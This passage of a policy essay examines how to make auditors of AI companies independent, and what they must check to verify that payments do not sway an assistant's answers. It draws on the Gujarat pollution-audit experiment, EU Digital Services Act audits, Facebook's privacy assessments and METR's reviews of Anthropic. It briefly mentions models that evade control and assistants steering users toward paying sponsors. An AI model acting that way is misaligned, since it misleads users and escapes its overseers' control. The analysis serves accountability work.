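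2. Information: can the board see launch memos, payment contracts and counterfactual test results without management's permission? Anthropic's trustees can ask for whatever their purpose reasonably requires, though the company may withhold confidential customer information or refuse clearly excessive requests. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter, receives everything that OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive. If managers never report a test of commercial influence to those directors, however, that right will not bring it to him.

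3. Money: do the board's members lose anything when it refuses revenue, and can the company pay its bills afterwards? Contracts can exert pressure even where investors have no votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026, more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The $117 billion it expects to keep from its share sales gives the directors room to refuse for now. They will have less once it is spent.

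4. Removal: who can dismiss the directors after an expensive refusal, and how soon? Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so a majority of them could drop an awkward colleague by waiting a few months. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. The most useful evidence is a dated decision in which the board turned down profitable business and its members were still in their seats a year later.

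## Choosing and paying the auditor

An external auditor can lose a client by criticising it, much as a director can lose a seat by refusing revenue. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this risk distorts auditors' reports, and what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who measures its pollution during three visits and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator tried a different arrangement for two years. Of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, 240 kept the old system and 233, chosen at random, moved to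 a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

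Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. They found 56% of those readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported almost 85%. The auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, compared with about 5% under the new system. For airborne dust, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit.

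Six months after the last audit visit, plants in the new system polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Capping a few extreme readings at plants under the old system reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Plants had good reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to roughly one plant in ten.

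The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most. Every plant under that system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment, a higher fee and repeat readings all at once, and the sample was too small to test each change alone. The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus began a year later. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it started, though Duflo and colleagues had no randomized comparison group without it. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe, and an auditor who faces checks but needs the plant's business next year still gains from a reputation for leniency.

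The experiment shows that auditors may report what their clients want even when the law threatens to disqualify them for it. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the research. The same rules may not work for AI companies, where auditors have no standard instrument for measuring commercial influence.

### X replaces a critical auditor

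The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly EU users. These services must commission a yearly independent audit, and they choose the auditor themselves. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative opinions on risk management. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to the risks its service posed. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but could not produce the document.

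X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, pointing out that the European Commission was already investigating it on the same duties and might reach different conclusions. For the second round, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold judgement on matters the Commission is investigating. BDO followed that advice and issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning that it reached no conclusion, on the risk duties FTI had found X in breach of.

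This doesn't prove that X changed auditors to escape criticism. The DSA permits a change, and other EU audit rules require one periodically. BDO's restraint was also common practice, since auditors from the same industry group had issued disclaimers for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress in the first round. They say they do this because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen, though Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. But X could have predicted BDO's approach from the group's published position. Of the nineteen services that had completed two rounds, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. An AI company under investigation for letting payment influence its answers could make the same change.

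### What PwC certified at Facebook

Giving a regulator a say over who does the audit is not enough either. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), but FTC staff had to approve the choice. The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and kind, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected.

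Facebook's managers described the programme in writing and declared it effective, and PwC then tested that assertion against criteria specific to the company. PwC concluded that the controls were operating effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through a personality quiz app. The public learned the scale only in 2018, when Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

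PwC's fee gave it a reason to be lenient, but no public evidence shows that the fee explains its conclusion. The order required PwC to assess whether Facebook's controls worked in general, which it could do without looking for data that had already leaked. The FTC's 2019 replacement order barred assessors from relying primarily on what Facebook's managers told them and gave the FTC the power to remove an assessor. An AI company's auditor would make the equivalent mistake if it accepted a manager's statement that ads run on separate systems and then tested only whether the company follows its own procedure for keeping them separate.

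### What each safeguard costs

If an outside body chooses the auditor, audit firms can't win business by being lenient, and the company can't switch to a friendlier firm after a bad report. The risk is that the outside body may choose badly or come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Drawing the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms limits this risk, because an official who wants to favour a company can't pick its auditor, though they may still influence which firms get onto the list.

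Payment is a separate choice, because a company can fund an audit without controlling the money. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. A cheaper reform is to require payment before the result, as New York's attorney general negotiated with credit rating agencies in 2008. The client then can't withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it can still hire a different agency next time. Paying from a central pool removes that threat too, if the fee covers the work. In Gujarat, covering the work meant nearly doubling the price of an audit.

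Rotation limits how close an auditor and a client can become, but it did not solve the problem in Gujarat. Under the old rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, yet false reports were still common because a lenient firm could find work at other plants. Rotation at the company's discretion can make things worse, as X's case suggests. A better rule would give the auditor a single fixed term of perhaps four years, with no renewal, and let only a regulator end it early. The auditor would then have less reason to please the company. At the end of each term, the company would lose an auditor familiar with its training systems and have to explain them to a new team.

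Back-checks put pressure on auditors even when someone repeats only a small part of their work. If a checker repeats a random share q of the readings, and an auditor has falsified k of them, the chance that the checker repeats at least one false reading is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If a second team repeats a fifth of an auditor's readings, it has a 20% chance of checking any single false reading, but an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten. An audit of an assistant could contain hundreds of counterfactual tests, so rerunning a fifth of them would probably catch an auditor who had invented more than a few results. The second team would need the same model version, hidden instructions and sources. AI companies replace models often, so they would have to store every audited version. Repeating the tests would also not reveal that the first auditor had asked the wrong questions.

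Legal liability is hard to set at the right level. Auditors who can never be sued may be careless, while those who face large claims may prefer to say nothing, which is one explanation for the disclaimers under the DSA. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would address this by revoking an auditor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This protects auditors who report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, making the serious ones harder to find.

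Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but it makes auditors independent only if the regulator checks their work and is willing to revoke licences. Licensing alone was not enough in Gujarat, where each four-person audit team had to meet technical standards and recertify every two years, and a firm could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Licensing also reduces the number of available firms, which matters in a field that already has few.

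### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are now choosing auditors. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

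In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that no date has been set for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there is a standard to apply. The auditor's job is unclear. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says that the team and the auditor are "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuous supervision, while under the accord the auditor is to assess whether controls work.

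Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, then issue a favourable report on its own work. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is plain from the accord's terms. The accord resembles Gujarat's old system in how auditors are selected and paid, but it lacks that system's licences and three-year limit.

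The accord does not mention commercial influence. The risks it names are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. It also tells companies to monitor "alignment", roughly whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. An assistant that steers users towards sponsors could reasonably count as misaligned, but the December statement ties alignment to "critical areas" and to models' access to digital systems. A company could so meet every deadline even if its assistant recommended whichever airline paid most. Microsoft, which places ads below Copilot's answers, is not among the six companies.

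The accord leaves the contracts to the companies, so they can still write good ones. OpenAI, for instance, could give its auditor a fixed term, pay the whole fee in advance and require the independent board committee to approve any dismissal. It could also add answer independence to the audit's scope and give the auditor the training reward, payment contracts and logged inputs needed to check it. Anyone judging the audits should ask to see the engagement letter, the contract that sets out an auditor's task, before reading the result.

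### Proposals to license or assign AI auditors

Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed more demanding systems. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Accounting firms also work for the companies they audit, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Most of the proposals focus more on who may be an auditor than on who chooses one.

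| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | The developer | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | A federal clearinghouse | AI companies, through fees they opt into | Accreditation and neutral assignment |

The U.S. House of Representatives bill's ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in OpenAI, but not from depending on OpenAI for half its income. The bill also provides for a separate assessment of the largest developers by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier federal draft that also relied on licensed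 organisations. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft would have required audits twice a year and shielded the auditors from liability.

The clearinghouse comes closest to the Gujarat experiment because it separates the auditor from the company in both selection and payment. But the fees are optional, so a company that expects a bad report could decline to join, or leave after receiving one, unless Congress made membership a condition of something the company needs. The Federation of American Scientists might reduce this problem by asking members to commit for several years.

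None of these proposals is designed to cover commercial influence. The FRONTIER Act's audits concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. If an assistant steered ten million people into overpaying by $200 each, they would lose $2 billion in total, but the bill would not count this as a catastrophic risk. The clearinghouse proposal also focuses on safety, but its accreditation standards could include a test of paid influence.

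State proposals have a similar focus, and some could make it harder for users to sue. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted voluntary panels that would certify AI products, and companies that met their standards would get some immunity from lawsuits over harm, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom backed a California bill of this kind, SB 813. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor agreed to coordinate it with another bill, AB 1405, to set standards for outside assessments, as MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported. If a certificate covered only dangerous capabilities but the immunity were broader, a company might use the immunity against customers who sued because a sponsored recommendation had led them to overpay. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting any immunity to what the auditor tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology's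 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public.

### Whether assigned auditors would know enough

The main objection to central assignment is that a company knows which experts understand its systems, while a government body may send people who don't. Expertise is scarce. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that even experienced researchers struggle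 to build tests that measure what they are supposed to.

A company choosing its own auditor would also face these problems, because it too would need to hire from a profession that doesn't exist. Gujarat offers more direct evidence, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems. Over the two years, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A smaller comparison that allowed for each plant's true pollution found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The firms apparently already knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it. This answers only part of the objection, because there is no fixed procedure for detecting a slanted recommendation, as there is for measuring dust in a chimney.

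Officials also do not need to understand every model to assign auditors centrally. They need to decide which firms are qualified and then draw one from the list. The U.S. House of Representatives bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, and a similar panel could set the qualifications for auditing commercial influence. A company could object in writing that an assigned firm lacked a particular skill or worked for a competitor. The panel would decide, and the company should not be able to name the replacement.

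An audit of commercial influence also needs a different mix of skills from a test for dangerous capabilities. Desai argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators and people experienced in examining controls and evidence. An accountant could trace commissions through the company's contracts while an engineer read the code that computes the training reward. Few firms now employ both kinds of specialist, so a body that assigns auditors might have to assemble teams from several firms.

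Better terms would attract more of these people. In Gujarat more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, probably because it paid well. AI specialists are far more expensive than pollution auditors, but the companies can afford them. Even a $50 million audit would cost OpenAI about 0.1% of its annualised revenue.

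## Setting what the auditor must examine

Even an auditor with a secure fee and no reason to please the company will find little if it examines the wrong things. The scope of an audit determines what the auditor examines, which audit criteria it applies and which tests it runs. The yearly audits under the DSA are good evidence of how much scope matters, because several firms have audited about twenty services under the same law and the reports are public.

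### Why most services fail while most obligations pass

A DSA auditor judges each obligation separately as positive, positive with comments or negative, and then normally gives the service an overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 72% of opinions on single obligations were positive in the first round, from late 2024, and 79% a year later, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. But 16 of 19 services received a negative overall opinion in the first round, as did 19 of 23 in the second. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) found that all 19 first-round reports except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion.

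These figures are consistent because a single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose a service has 50 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94<sup>50</sup>, or about 95%. In the second round, one service received positive conclusions on 97% of its obligations but still got a negative overall opinion.

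Readers learn very little from an overall opinion of this kind. In the second round, services most often failed the obligation to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to contest the decision. A service that was slow to send those messages could get the same overall grade as one that had ignored serious risks. Auditors also differed over how to reach the grade. X had no negative opinion on any obligation in the second round, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

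The percentages for single obligations also need to be read with care. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work. The three percentages it reports add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion for 18% of services on the duty to assess systemic risks, one of the law's most important duties. A rise in positive opinions may mean that services are complying better, or that they and their auditors have settled on easier criteria.

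The third round covers 2025–26. If it follows the second round's timetable, its reports will be due in late November and December 2026. Gjorgjiev and colleagues, who also work at KPMG, expect it to include researchers' access to data, new guidelines on protecting minors, and a code of conduct on disinformation, which covers political advertising and where ads appear. None of this would require an auditor to test whether payment changes what a service recommends.

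### Criteria borrowed from the company

The DSA uses words such as "promptly" and "frequently" without defining them, so somebody has to decide what they mean before compliance can be audited. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Ernst & Young (EY), the auditor of five large social media platforms, left this to the company being audited. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law into its report as the audit criteria and, where it could, added "Management's definition". Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Facebook a definition was inadequate.

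One consequence concerned the rule that platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep the setting, so people could not effectively choose it. EY did not mention the problem, since it had never worked out what an effective choice would require. Another rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that EY accepted a user's stated age as meeting that standard at Meta. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 would therefore count as an adult. Meta had stopped showing ads to users it identified as minors, but that does not help a child whom it takes for an adult.

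An audit of an assistant could fail in the same way. If OpenAI defined "influence" for the auditor, it might count only advertisers' text that appears in the model's input. An honest auditor would then pass a model whose training reward included ad clicks.

Publishing the company's definitions does have some value, because critics can now dispute them. Outsiders learned from the audit that Facebook regards 72 hours as "timely" for deciding complaints, and that it starts to suspend people for "frequently" posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year.

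### Gaps, thin tests and algorithms

EY declined to give an opinion on fourteen provisions for Facebook, and KPMG on six for TikTok, because of open Commission investigations. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA, which allows a company to redact confidential material from the public report but does not excuse the auditor from doing the work. EY also stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the reason. KPMG skipped, among others, TikTok's duty to keep a public library of its ads. TikTok later gave the Commission binding commitments to improve that library, so the audit had left out a real problem. FTI, by contrast, gave an opinion on X's risk duties despite an open investigation.

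When auditors did examine something, they seldom tested it much. For one rule on reporting illegal content, EY described inspecting "a submission" to Facebook and confirming that the platform sent a receipt. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send many reports and watch what the platform did, as happened under an earlier German law.

The audit standard the firms followed, ISAE 3000, partly explains this caution. It offers five ways to gather evidence: inspecting records, watching a procedure, asking people, confirming with third parties and repeating a procedure. Solarova and colleagues point out that accountants developed these methods for fairly stable systems. A payment control that works in March will probably work in June, but a recommendation system may have been retrained several times by then.

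In the four reports compared, the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence also reached the harsher conclusion. KPMG wrote that it could not tell whether TikTok's options for changing recommendations had worked throughout the year, and its conclusion was negative. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube tells minors from adults, gave no accuracy figure, and reached a positive conclusion. Four reports from two firms can't establish a general pattern, since KPMG may be stricter than EY. But if admitting such limits tends to lead to negative opinions, auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason to write less about what they could not check.

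The most damaging limit here was a clause about algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements for TikTok and LinkedIn. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may favour certain results, which Holznagel argues is a reason to examine them. EY did inspect documents and code to confirm that the main factors behind YouTube's recommendations matched its public description. This showed that the description was accurate, but not how the recommendations affect users. An audit of answer independence with the same clause would exclude the assistant's answers, even though the promise is only about those answers.

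### Eight platforms and one rule on influencers

Differences between auditors are easiest to see when they apply the same short rule. Article 26(2) of the DSA requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial, and to make that declaration clear to everyone who sees the post. In practice, it covers influencers, who are paid to promote products in their posts. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors applied the rule to eight platforms in the first round of audits. All eight passed, four of them with comments.

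The auditors checked different things. The only step all eight took was to ask managers or the staff responsible how the process worked. Seven platforms had a switch that added a label such as "Paid partnership", and for five of them the auditor checked that other users could see the label. Only two audits covered the label's translation into other EU languages. Only Deloitte's report on LinkedIn gave a sample size, which was one video. EY's report on Pinterest did not mention the label that Pinterest promotes to influencers.

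X had no switch for declaring commercial content and expected users to type a hashtag such as #ad. FTI took a lenient view and accepted this, but recommended a proper tag. X declined to add one, citing FTI's positive conclusion. YouTube also passed, although people uploading videos from its mobile app could not declare commercial content in the same way as on a computer. YouTube agreed to fix this.

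The comparison does not prove that any of the eight broke the law, because nobody had defined how prominent or convenient a declaration must be. Annabell and colleagues had found earlier that the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were hard to find and see. In the second round, KPMG counted one negative opinion on this rule, for a service that offered no such label on one of its features.

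### The auditors' defence

Auditors can fairly answer that they were the first to do this work. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that accountants have had decades to agree on how to audit a bank, whereas platform auditing began with no common metrics or reporting formats. The EU's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no thresholds. They also tell auditors to define their criteria using information from the company, including its own benchmarks, which makes EY's approach easier to understand. KPMG has called for more guidance on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. If an accounting firm invented its own reading of an untested law, a court might also disagree with it.

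This defence explains the differing readings better than it explains the thin testing. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EU rules count measurements and experiments on algorithmic systems as tests, and require auditors to justify their sample sizes. Under the same rules, FTI applied readability tests to X's terms of service and disclosed the benchmark it used. FTI lost X as a client before the next round, which may have discouraged other firms from similar testing.

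Solarova and colleagues warn that very detailed standards could become too rigid for platforms that differ from one another and keep changing. A sensible compromise is to specify what the auditor must establish and what counts as failure, but let the auditor improve the test.

There is also an argument that audits of AI companies are premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that the companies do not make structured safety claims that can be cleanly verified or falsified, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to auditing that risk, but answer independence is easier to audit because much of it concerns payments, data flows and decisions that ought to have left records.

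### A model scope for answer independence

The scope below turns the promise that money does not influence answers into six claims. The first four together make up OpenAI's promise, and the last two cover commissions and the conversations that are supposed to stay free of ads. The "agreed limit" is the smallest shift in recommendations that counts as a breach, fixed and published before testing starts.

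| Claim | Record to inspect | Test to run | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees no advertiser data while it writes | Complete inputs for a random sample of conversations, including hidden instructions, saved notes and search results | Buy ads for an invented brand, then look for its name in inputs and answers | Any bid, brand list or ad text in an input, unless the user shared the ad |
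| Ad revenue plays no part in training | Reward code, training data lists and raters' instructions for every version released | Repeat a training step that used commercial data without that data, and compare the two models | Any ad, purchase or retention signal in the reward, or a shift above the agreed limit |
| Ad income decides no launch | Launch memos, the figures shown to decision-makers, bonus plans | Trace a random selection of launches, and interview staff whose objections managers overruled | A decision that relied on ad income or a stand-in such as commercial queries |
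| A separate system chooses the ads | Data flows and access permissions between the two systems | Switch the ad system off for a random share of conversations and compare the answers | Data passing from ads to answers, or a shift above the agreed limit |
| No seller's payment changes a recommendation | Every contract that pays for sales, referrals or placement, matched to the accounts | Counterfactual test with and without the payment terms | An undisclosed contract, or a shift above the agreed limit |
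| No ads appear in excluded conversations | Definitions, error rates and logs of the system that screens conversations | Scripted conversations that outside reviewers have sorted in advance | More ads than an agreed rate in conversations the reviewers would exclude |

Suppose an auditor advertises an invented brand of coffee machine, the Velmora, and the assistant recommends it to someone who never shared the ad. The name must then have leaked from the ads business. The auditor would have to keep the brand's web page out of search results, because the assistant might otherwise find it there. Passing this test would not clear the company, because the model could still favour advertisers it already knows from training.

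Launch decisions are the hardest of the six to audit. A manager can know roughly what a feature will earn even if no memo contains the figure, as the Chrome dispute at Google showed. An auditor can find a decision that relied on revenue but can't prove that none did. The auditor should therefore limit the opinion to the launches it traced and the evidence available for them.

Across the whole scope, the auditor or an outside panel should write the definitions after hearing the company's comments. A missing record should count as a failure, because otherwise a company that kept no launch memos could never fail the third claim. The auditor should choose the dates and model versions and cover the full year, since a company that knew the date of a test could behave well for a week. If a regulator is already investigating, the auditor should still report the facts but can leave the legal conclusion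 open.

The auditor should also give a separate opinion on each claim and no overall grade. Under the DSA's method, a company that mislabelled two ads and one that trained its model on ad clicks would both receive a negative overall opinion. A user deciding whether to trust the assistant's advice needs to know which of these the company did.

### What each level of access can show

An auditor with only public access (published policies and screenshots) can catch a missing label or a forbidden sponsored link, but can learn little about why an assistant recommended one product over another.

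Test accounts let an auditor check more. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors use them to simulate users, then record and analyse the system's responses. They cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have missed this. An auditor of an assistant could use test accounts to run the scripted conversations for the sixth claim and much of the invented-brand test for the first. But the auditor could not use them to remove a sponsor from a live product's hidden instructions, so they can rarely provide evidence that payment caused a recommendation. The company might also recognise the accounts and treat them differently.

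Only internal records can settle the claims about training, launches and contracts. But the company decides which records to hand over, unless the auditor can search them itself. The auditor can use test accounts to check what it receives. If it holds 500 conversations with the assistant and then asks for the company's logs for that month, the logs should include all 500, with the same answers. If 40 are missing, the auditor knows that the logs are incomplete.

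Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how much access can vary even with the same evaluator and company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for a second project, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic described METR's access during this project as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

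### When the auditor sees more than the public

The second project examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Although it did not concern advertising, it shows what can happen to a well-informed outsider's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. It wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

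METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know where the gaps are but can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, which matters because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give it the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

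The access was still worth having, because the public version of Anthropic's risk report did not show how close the company thought it was to doubling the speed of its research with AI. In that version, released in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. A private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

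None of this was an audit in the strict sense, which would state an opinion on whether the company had met a standard. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. A company that hires an auditor for answer independence could give it the same right to disclose redactions as METR. The contract could also limit redactions to listed categories, such as users' personal data and security details, forbid the company to redact a finding of failure, and require the complete report to go to a regulator. The Commission receives the audit reports under the DSA, whereas the Commons committee had to ask Anthropic to cooperate voluntarily.

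Anthropic's reason for secrecy would also carry less weight in an audit of commercial influence, because a yes-or-no answer on whether a training reward uses ad clicks would not help anyone build a better model. Details of how a company trains its models faster could clearly help a competitor. The complete code for a training reward might too, so an auditor could reasonably keep it private.

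## Requiring companies to disclose payments and results

Anthropic could decide how much of METR's evidence the public saw. A disclosure law takes that kind of choice away from the company. It might require a label beside each paid result, a public register of who paid whom, or a record of every test, filed before anyone knows the outcome. Governments have tried all of these, mostly on search engines and drug companies, with very uneven success.

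### Labels on paid results

In July 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained that seven search companies were hiding advertisements among their results. FTC staff (2002) replied with a letter distinguishing two ways of selling influence. In paid placement, a website pays to rank higher than relevance alone would put it, while in paid inclusion it pays to be in the index from which the search engine draws its results. The staff wanted clear labels on paid placements and a plain explanation of paid inclusion.

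The companies partly disclosed paid placement. Eleven of their 12 search sites separated paid rankings from other results, but some labeled them with vague words such as "Spotlight" and some didn't label them at all. None of the companies that sold paid inclusion explained it adequately. Despite these shortcomings, the staff recommended no formal action.

By 2013 paid results had become harder to spot, and FTC staff sent further letters to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones. Engle (2013), the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, asked the specialised sites to make clear when their results rested "at least in part on payment by a third party". The FTC's announcement applies the guidance to any future form of search and mentions voice assistants. An AI assistant that recommends products fits that description. But the letters are only guidance, and the FTC would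 still have to show that a missing label was likely to mislead people.

For an assistant, paid inclusion would mean that the company sells places among the sources the assistant searches, which can skew an answer even if it contains no ad. Under the 2002 letter, the company would still have to explain how it selected those sources.

Labels help only people who recognise them. In a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, 51% of people who used search engines could identify the sponsored links (*Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025*, 2025). Those aged 16 to 24 did worst, at 37%, compared with 59% of those over 65. People also overestimate this ability. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 81% of adults felt confident about recognising advertising, though that figure comes from a later survey and covers all advertising,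 so the comparison is rough.

Disclosure labels also help only if someone attaches them. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites research from 2018 in which only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest, where the creator earns a commission on sales, carried any disclosure. An assistant that earned commissions on hotel bookings would make money the same way. One company is easier to police than thousands of creators, but an outsider can't see which of its assistant's recommendations earn money.

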